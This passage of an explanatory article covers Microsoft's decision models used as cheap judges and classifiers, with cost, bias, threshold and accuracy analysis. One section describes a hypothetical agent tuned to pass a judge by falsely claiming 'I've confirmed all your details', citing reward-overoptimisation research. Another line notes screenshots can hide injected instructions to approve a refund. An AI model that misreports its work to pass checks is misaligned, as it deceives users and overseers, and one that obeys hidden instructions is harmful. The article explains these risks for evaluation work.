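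The written part is expensive because output tokens typically cost four to six times as much as input tokens, according to Microsoft's October post *Making evaluations cost-efficient*. Foundry makes hundreds of thousands of judge calls a day, and Microsoft had already cut their cost in several ways. It moved the fixed instructions to the start of the prompt so that servers could reuse earlier computation. This raised the share of input tokens that qualify for a discount from under 1% to about 70%. A more compact format cut output by about 30%, and grading five or six criteria in one call cut input by 61% to 71%.

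LLM judges also vary between runs. GPT-4.1 mini changed 5% of its verdicts when Kim and Qardahji ran their checks twice. At that rate, about five verdicts in a test of 100 responses would change even if the agent stayed the same, so if a new version scores a point or two higher, the difference may come from the judge.

Some errors are systematic. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues asked LLMs which of two answers was better, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on only 65% of the pairs. The researchers also padded answers by repeating points in different words, which fooled GPT-3.5 in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. Those models are old, but the problem remains. In *Evaluating AI Agents* (2026), Microsoft's jamesasher writes that a judge should ideally behave like an experienced specialist, and that developers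 need to reduce its systematic biases for that to happen.

A decision model doesn't use compute to generate text. It also can't favour the first of two responses if it grades them one at a time. But it may still give long responses higher scores than they deserve, because scoring in a single pass doesn't remove that bias. A developer can check for it by comparing the model's grades with human grades, separately for short and long responses.

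### From a criterion to a pass or fail

In a post from the same day, Microsoft describes two ways to score with a quality rubric in Foundry. The judge can rate each criterion from 1 to 5, with optional weights, or work through a checklist on which every applicable item must pass.

An average rating can hide a serious failure. Suppose a restaurant's booking agent must never accept a booking for more than eight people. If the agent gets a 5 on nine equally weighted criteria and a 1 on this one, it averages 4.6 out of 5, even though it would fail on a checklist.

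Both formats have fixed answers, so they suit a decision model. The evaluator, the Foundry component that runs the check, turns the model's probabilities into a score and a verdict. The developer sets the pass mark with `probability_threshold`, which defaults to 0.75.

Another criterion for the booking agent in Microsoft's post is that it confirms the party size, date, time and contact details before it commits a booking. Suppose a customer asks for a table for six on Friday at seven. The agent replies, "Six people, this Friday at 7 p.m. Shall I book it?" The customer agrees, and the agent makes the booking with the phone number stored in the customer's account. The check could then run as follows, with invented probabilities:

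1. The evaluator sends the conversation and the criterion to the model, with "pass" and "fail" as the possible answers.
2. The model returns 0.68 for "pass" and 0.32 for "fail".
3. The evaluator compares 0.68 with the threshold of 0.75 and records a fail.

At a threshold of 0.5, the same conversation would pass. The agent never confirmed the phone number, so a strict reader would agree with the failing grade.

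Kim and Qardahji tested the model with several evaluators, including those for coherence and task completion, and found that results varied a lot between evaluators. They also give rubric criteria as an example of suitable questions. Microsoft's own hosted safety models grade safety rubrics instead, with one verdict on whether the agent did something forbidden and another on whether it refused something it should have allowed.

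Arize's *Jev-as-a-judge* describes a similar use of a decision model: an experimental feature that grades agent logs with Jev and also returns no written explanation.

### The comparison with 12 LLM judges

Kim and Qardahji ran Microsoft-Decision-1 and 12 LLM judges behind the same evaluators, on the same labelled checks:

| Measure | Microsoft-Decision-1 | The 12 LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per check | 0.59 seconds | 2.14 to 8.97 seconds |
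| Cost of 1,000 checks | $0.12 | $0.70 to $34.39 |
| Output per check | about 2 tokens | 170 to 440 tokens |

The testers measured the times on 60 coherence and task completion checks, sent one at a time, and advise readers to treat the ratios as rough. The 0.59 seconds is about seven times the 85 milliseconds that Microsoft advertised at launch. At $0.042 per million tokens, a price of $0.12 per 1,000 checks implies about 2,900 input tokens per check, three times as many as in the launch test. One chip would read that many tokens in about a tenth of a second by the earlier estimate, so the network and the evaluation service probably account for most of the 0.59 seconds.

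The cost comparison leaves out the discount for reused input. If an LLM judge reads 2,900 tokens and writes 300, output costs five times as much as input, and 70% of the input gets a discount of 50% to 90%, the bill falls by 23% to 42%. Even then, the cheapest LLM judge would cost more than three times as much as Microsoft's model.

At the published rates, grading 10,000 conversations on five criteria would cost $6 with Microsoft's model and between $35 and about $1,720 with the LLM judges. The saving over the cheapest LLM is too small to matter for an occasional test, but it matters more to a company that continuously grades everything its agents do.

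On repeated runs, Microsoft's model changed its verdict about half as often as GPT-5.5. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but Kim and Qardahji didn't repeat the checks with the newer LLM judges.

The accuracy results are less favorable to Microsoft's model. The table compares it at two thresholds with four strong LLM judges: GPT-5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the Luna and Sol versions of GPT-5.6.

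| Judge | Failing responses caught | Good responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-Decision-1, threshold 0.75 | 78% | 70% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1, threshold 0.5 | 69% | 79% |
| The four LLM judges | 75% to 78% | 78% to 80% |

At a threshold of 0.75, Microsoft's model caught more failing responses than 10 of the 12 LLM judges, mostly because it was stricter. The average of its two rates is 74% at either threshold, so raising the threshold only traded missed failures for wrongly rejected good responses. To catch about as many failures as the four LLM judges, Microsoft's model had to reject 8 to 10 more of every 100 good responses than they did. A gap of this size is compatible with the Copilot team's "competitive" result at launch.

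Kim and Qardahji also warn that the probability isn't the chance that the verdict is right. In 241 checks, the probability was within 0.15 of the 0.75 threshold, and only 51% of those verdicts were right. A strict threshold makes verdicts in this range less accurate even if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. For example, a response with a 0.70 chance of being good fails, and that verdict is wrong 70% of the time. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.90, a perfectly calibrated judge would get about 58% of these verdicts right.

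Having people review the borderline cases isn't enough, because only 74% of the verdicts on the remaining checks were right.

### Using the scores to decide what people read

Microsoft's *Turn Human Feedback into a Reusable Quality Bar for AI Agents* (2026) describes a team whose agent handled 10,000 conversations in a week, of which people reviewed 50. If 5% of the conversations were failures, Microsoft's model would catch 390 of the 500 failures at the default threshold and the error rates above, but it would also flag 2,850 good conversations. About 12% of the flagged conversations would be failures. If the team picked its 50 conversations from the flagged ones, it would find about six failures, compared with two or three in a random sample.

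That is a useful improvement for $1.20, the cost of checking each conversation once. But a manager who saw "32% of conversations failed" on a dashboard would be badly misled, because the real figure is 5%.

The team could then run an LLM judge on the 3,240 flagged conversations to remove false alarms and get reasons for the failures. With the most expensive of the 12 judges, this would cost about $111, compared with $344 for running that judge on all the conversations. It wouldn't catch the 110 failures that the decision model missed, so people should also read some of the conversations that passed.

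### No reasons, and no cure for vague criteria

When the booking agent gets 0.68, the developer knows it failed but not why. An LLM judge might write that the agent never confirmed the phone number. That explanation may be wrong, but it gives the developer something to check.

A developer can recover part of the explanation by splitting the criterion into separate questions about party size, date, time and contact details. If the first three score above 0.9 and the last scores 0.31, the problem is clearly the contact details. But requiring every item to pass increases false alarms. If the judge passed good responses 70% of the time on each of four items, and its errors were independent, only 24% of good responses would pass all four. The judge would probably do better than 70% on such narrow questions, but a developer who splits a criterion should still reset the thresholds using labelled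 examples, as with the agent logs in the October tests.

A checklist also helps with criteria that are too vague to grade. Microsoft's *Let the LLM Judge, Let Code Do the Math* describes a team that stopped asking a model how big a piece of work was and gave it a checklist instead. The model's answers became more consistent and easier to explain. Husain and Saha similarly recommend pass/fail grading over rating scales because it encourages clear criteria.

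People can interpret some criteria in different ways. Suppose five people rate whether a reply is "appropriately brief", and three say yes. Developers usually combine these ratings into a single "pass" and count an AI judge as wrong if it disagrees. But the two who said no may have interpreted the criterion in an equally valid way. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* found that forcing raters to choose one answer can lead developers to select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one they would have chosen if raters could mark every answer they considered reasonable.

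A probability of 0.6 from a decision model could reflect this disagreement. It could equally mean that the criterion is clear but the model can't tell whether the reply meets it. The developer has to read the reply and the criterion to find out which, and if the criterion is unclear, only rewriting it solves the problem.

### Tuning an agent until the judge approves

Microsoft wants developers to use evaluations to improve their agents as well as measure them. In *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, Brady (2026) describes a loop in which a developer defines a good answer, finds a recurring failure, tests possible fixes and compares the best one with the current version. The Agent Optimizer tool helps find the fixes. The airline Gulf Air told Microsoft that this kind of work let it correct errors in how its agent interpreted business logic.

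The risk is that the loop rewards whatever the judge passes, including responses that only look right. The error rates from the November test show how this could happen. At the default threshold, the judge passes 70% of good responses and 22% of bad ones. Compare three versions of an agent:

| Version | Good responses | Bad responses that pass | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 22% | 60.4% |
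| Better at the task | 85% | 22% | 62.8% |
| More convincing when wrong | 80% | 40% | 64.0% |

The third version is no better than the current one, but it gets the highest pass rate. It might, for example, have learned to write "I've confirmed all your details" whether or not it had. A developer who relies on the pass rate would choose it over the version that really improved.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one large model's scores as the true quality of a response, trained other models to imitate those scores, and then optimised a language model against the imitations. As optimisation continued, the imitation scores kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell.

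In one of their methods, the language model writes many responses and the program keeps the one with the highest imitation score. The gain in true quality roughly followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where *d* measures how far the selected responses have moved from what the model would normally write, and α and β are positive constants that depend on the imitation. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance it is back to zero, and beyond it the optimised responses are worse than the originals. Better imitations can take more optimisation before quality falls.

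Microsoft-Decision-1 is a different kind of judge, so these results don't show where its peak would be. Trying a dozen prompts also involves far less optimisation than training a model on millions of scores. But heavy optimisation is affordable, since a million checks cost about $120. The model's consistency could also make the problem worse. If it passes a certain kind of bad response every time, an optimiser can exploit that error, whereas random errors partly cancel out.

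Chance alone can mislead a developer who tries many versions. If 20 equally good versions are each graded on a separate set of 200 test responses, the highest-scoring one will beat the average pass rate by about six percentage points. Testing the winner on new responses removes the effect of this luck, but it doesn't reveal a version that has learned to exploit the judge's errors, because the same judge will repeat them.

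For that, the developer needs graders that played no part in the tuning. People can grade a sample from the old and new versions without knowing which is which, and a different LLM judge can provide a cheaper second check. Agent Optimizer never changes an agent in production automatically, so someone can always do this before customers get the new version. Correcting the pass rate for the judge's known error rates isn't a substitute, because tuning can change those rates, as it did for the third version in the table.

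## 18 November 2026: Microsoft-Decision-1.1 and a new base model

Microsoft released a successor, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, 40 days after the first model. Satya Nadella announced it on 17 November at Ignite, Microsoft's annual technology conference, and the Foundry team published a post the next day. In that post, Microsoft promises better accuracy, better calibration and more than twice the speed. The new version also accepts images. It uses Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B as its base model instead of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B.

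### A Google model instead of Microsoft's own

In October, Srivastava promised to change the base and mentioned only MAI and OpenAI models. The wording didn't rule out others, but few readers would have expected a Google model. Microsoft had plenty of its own. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) came out during the same conference, and Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports that the new MAI models included two for writing code.

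Size is again a likely reason. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 25.2 billion parameters, according to *FW-Gemma-4-26B-A4B-IT*, Microsoft's catalog page for the unmodified model. MAI Cyber 1 Flash, a small model by MAI standards, has 137 billion, more than five times as many.

The model is also good for its size. A chart on Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page gives it an Elo score of 1442. Qwen3.5-27B, which is three times as large as Microsoft's old base, scores 1404, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scores 1354. Elo scores come from head-to-head comparisons, and Gemma's 38-point lead over Qwen means winning about 55% of them. But Gemma wrote out its reasoning before answering, so its score, like Qwen's, is a weak guide to how well it chooses in a single pass.

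Google publishes Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba also uses for Qwen3.5-9B. Earlier Gemma models had a more restrictive licence, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. The model was released on Google Cloud on 3 April 2026, according to the platform's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* page, so Microsoft could have started from it in October.

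The switch should satisfy customers who objected to a Chinese base, though Microsoft still depends on another company's account of the training data. Google also sells a competing decision model, Gemini Decision 1.

### How a larger network can answer faster

Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. It has nearly three times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-9B but uses only 3.8 billion of them for any one token. The "A4B" in its name stands for about 4 billion active parameters. Qwen3.5-9B is a dense model, so every token passes through the whole network.

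In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small subnetworks, the experts, and a router that chooses among them. For each token, such a layer works as follows:

1. The router gives every expert a raw score, based on the network's current representation of the token.
2. The layer keeps the few experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. Softmax turns the scores of the chosen experts into weights that add up to 1.
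4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs according to the weights.

If a layer picks two experts with raw scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Each layer picks separately for every token. The router learns during training which experts to use, and developers don't assign the experts to subjects such as law or medicine. Because each token uses only some of the experts, the whole network can store more than a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters, for about the same amount of arithmetic per token.

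The table compares the two base models, using the earlier assumptions of two operations per active parameter and a chip that sustains 500 trillion operations a second. It excludes the computation needed to compare tokens with one another.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 9 billion | 25.2 billion |
| Parameters used per token | about 9 billion | 3.8 billion |
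| Memory at two bytes per parameter | 18 GB | 50 GB |
| Arithmetic for 950 tokens | 34 ms | 14 ms |
| Arithmetic for 32,768 tokens | 1.2 s | 0.5 s |

### The new base or the new engine

Microsoft's figure of "more than twice as fast" covers both the new base and a custom inference engine, the software Microsoft wrote to run the model on the chips. The new base needs about 2.4 times less arithmetic, which seems enough to explain the whole speedup, but the figure doesn't show how much each change contributed.

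For short requests, the new base probably accounts for only part of the gain in speed. The first version took 85 milliseconds on questions averaging about 950 tokens. If 34 of those were spent on arithmetic, the other 51 went to work such as handling the request and moving data. The new base would then save 20 milliseconds, bringing the total to 65 and making the model only 1.3 times as fast. To halve the original time, the engine would have to save another 22 milliseconds or so. For the longest inputs, arithmetic takes up nearly all the time, and the new base alone could make the model more than twice as fast.

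Even a short request to a mixture-of-experts model can make the chip load most of the 50 gigabytes from memory, because different tokens need different experts. At 4 terabytes a second, this takes about 13 milliseconds, while loading the dense model's 18 gigabytes takes less than 5. A single request of 200 tokens could therefore take longer on the new base than on the old one. A good engine can reduce this problem by processing several customers' requests together, so that they share the loading.

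*Hill-climbing Inkling 2 Mini inference on one RTX PRO 6000* (Rogge, 2026) gives an idea of how much the software matters. A coding agent spent an afternoon tuning the software that runs Inkling 2 Mini, another mixture-of-experts model with about 26 billion parameters, and raised its output by 40%, from 136 to 190.6 tokens a second. That test measured text generation, which has different bottlenecks from single-pass scoring. Still, a 40% gain on top of the 1.3-times speedup from the new base would make a short request about 1.8 times as fast, close to Microsoft's claim.

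### A lower average on a larger test

Version 1.1 averaged 78.8% accuracy in Microsoft's evaluation, which used 102 benchmarks and more than 385,000 questions kept out of training. 남's *MS, 디시전 1.1 공개…"기존 LLM보다 10배 빠르고 비용은 200분의 1* (2026), a Korean report on Nadella's speech, reports that this was the highest average among eight decision models. The model led in seven of nine ability categories, so a company whose work falls in the other two might do better with a rival.

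The first version averaged 83.5% on 36 benchmarks, so its score can't be compared directly with version 1.1's 78.8% on 102. If all 36 are among the 102, version 1.1 could have reached its average with 86% on those 36 and about 75% on the other 66, which would make it better than the first version on the old benchmarks. It could also have reached the same average with 81% on the old benchmarks and 77.6% on the new ones, which would make it worse on the old ones. Finding out which version is more accurate requires running both on the same questions.

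According to 남, version 1.1 scored 68 on Artificial Analysis's Decision Index 2.1, six points more than the first version. This is a substantial improvement, because most parts of the index give about 50 points for declining every question. On those parts, a six-point gain could mean that accuracy rose by 12 percentage points with the same Brier score, or that accuracy rose by six percentage points and the Brier score fell by 0.06. The gain could also come partly from declining to answer more often.

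Version 1.1 scored 68 points, ahead of Jev 1.14, Gemini Decision 1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, but it was near the top only briefly, if at all. On 20 November, the AI infrastructure company Baseten released bison-1, which scored 76, one point more than Liquid AI's d1.2-ultra. Faisal (2026) reports in *Baseten Launches Bison-1 and Groundhog-1* that Baseten built bison-1 on the dense 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. By the same rough calculation, bison-1 needs about eight times as much arithmetic per token as Microsoft's model. Subquadratic's Snap 1.3 scored 77 in December.

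Srivastava, who led the work on version 1.1, told Technopolis News that models tuned too closely to published benchmarks tend to disappoint in real companies (*Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup*, 2026). He named Microsoft's model and a competitor, Jev, as exceptions. His argument is reasonable as an explanation for results like these, but it doesn't easily explain a gap of eight points on this index, since 45% of the index consists of private tests. Microsoft may also not have tested against the strongest models, because its own evaluation compared only eight, while Faisal counts 19 on the Decision Index.

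### Screenshots and questions with several right answers

Developers can now include images in the instructions for a decision. A customer who can't describe an error might send a screenshot, and the model can use it to pick the right team. This didn't require the new base, because Qwen3.5-9B can interpret images too. Images also give attackers another place to hide instructions. A check that scans only a message's text would miss a sentence in a screenshot telling the model to approve a refund.

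Microsoft's example code for version 1.1 covers two ways to use a list of options: selecting exactly one, or identifying every option that applies. Suppose a customer writes, "The export button crashes, and you charged me twice." If the model has to choose one team, softmax makes the probabilities of all the options add up to 1. Engineering might get 0.50 and billing 0.49, which looks like doubt even though both answers are clearly right. When several options can apply, each needs its own probability from 0 to 1, and the total needn't be 1. Engineering might then get 0.96 and billing 0.95, and the application would send the ticket to both.

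A developer could do this with the first version by asking a separate `noul` question about each team. Either way, errors add up over a long list of labels, as they do over a chain of decisions. The developer may also need a different threshold for each label, since wrongly alerting the security team is a more serious mistake than wrongly adding a "billing" tag.

### Where customers can use it, and for how much

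Version 1.1 is available in Foundry, on OpenRouter and through Vercel, which hosts web applications and forwards requests to AI models. Technopolis News reports that more than a quarter of the AI requests Vercel forwarded in October went to decision models. Their share of spending is smaller, because one agent run can include dozens of tiny decisions and only a few expensive LLM calls. TypeSafe remains far ahead on OpenRouter, where its models answered more than 1.5 billion requests in the week before Ignite.

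The price in Foundry now depends on where Microsoft processes the data:

| Processing | Price per million input tokens | A million decisions of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Global | $0.042 | $21 |
| Within the US | $0.046 | $23 |
| Within the EU | $0.050 | $25 |
| Within the Asia-Pacific region | $0.050 | $25 |

Output remains free. Keeping the data in the EU adds 19% to the price, or $4 per million decisions. Customers can also reserve computing capacity, according to the Microsoft post with the shipping example.

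The global price is the same as the first version's, although the new base needs much less arithmetic. By the earlier estimate, the computing cost falls from 3 cents per million tokens to about 1.3 cents. If that is roughly right, Microsoft could leave its chips idle more than two thirds of the time and still cover their cost, which would make it easier to keep spare capacity for busy periods.

Nadella said in his speech that version 1.1 is more than ten times faster than an LLM and costs one two-hundredth as much. Microsoft measured much smaller gains in Copilot, which uses a decision model to choose which LLM should handle a request and how long it should reason. This was 2.2 times faster and 4.4 times cheaper than using a large LLM, with similar accuracy.

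More than 4,000 customers reportedly used Microsoft's decision models in the first five weeks. One is Epic, which makes medical software and uses the models in patient services, care and administration. Microsoft warns against letting the original model make healthcare decisions alone, so it matters which of these decisions a person checks.

### Old thresholds on a new model

The first version stayed in use after the announcement. It runs the ready-made steps in Logic Apps, according to Microsoft, and it is the judge that Kim and Qardahji presented. Customers who switch can keep their request format and may not have to change their code, because the `model` field contains a name they chose. If an application's thresholds no longer fit after the switch, it will keep running without showing an error message.

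Suppose both versions rank a company's yes/no cases in exactly the same order. The new version might still be more cautious, with differences between raw scores that are 1.5 times smaller, or more confident, with differences 1.5 times larger. The probabilities would change as follows:

| First version | More cautious new version | More confident new version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.964 |
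| 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.992 |
| 0.99 | 0.955 | 0.999 |

At a threshold of 0.96, the cautious version would send a case to a person even if the first version had given it 0.99. The confident version would act alone on cases the first version had given 0.90. To keep making the same decisions, the company would have to lower its threshold to 0.89 for the cautious version or raise it to 0.992 for the confident one.

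Better calibration can also raise costs if a company keeps its old threshold. In the earlier refund example, where a mistake costs $50 and a review $2, the right threshold for a well-calibrated model is 0.96. A company that found the first version overconfident might have raised its threshold to 0.99. If version 1.1 is well calibrated and the company keeps 0.99, people will review refunds that would be cheaper to approve automatically. For 1,500 such refunds with an average probability of 0.975, automatic approval would cost $1,875 in mistakes, while review would cost $3,000. The company would spend an extra $1,125 by keeping the old threshold.

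In practice, the new version will also rank some cases differently, so no formula can convert old thresholds into new ones. A company can run both versions on the same requests for a while and let only the old one make decisions. This adds $21 for a million requests of 500 tokens each. The company can then pick the threshold at which the new version sends the same share of cases to people as the old one did. That keeps the reviewers' workload stable but doesn't show how many automatic decisions are wrong.

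To find that out, the company needs cases with known answers. If about 96% of the answers above the threshold are right, measuring this to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,500 labelled answers. Scoring them costs a few cents, but having people label them at $2 each costs $3,000. A small company might accept a wider margin of error, or stay on the first version for as long as Microsoft offers it.

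Customers who work in languages other than English have an extra reason to test version 1.1. The new base, Gemma 4 26B A4B, supports over 140 languages, compared with 201 languages and dialects for the old base, Qwen3.5-9B, so it may have trouble with some texts that the old one could handle. Microsoft also offers version 1.1 as a judge. Teams that use it to grade AI agents also have reason to check their pass marks, because Kim and Qardahji used Microsoft-Decision-1 when they measured error rates at the default threshold of 0.75.
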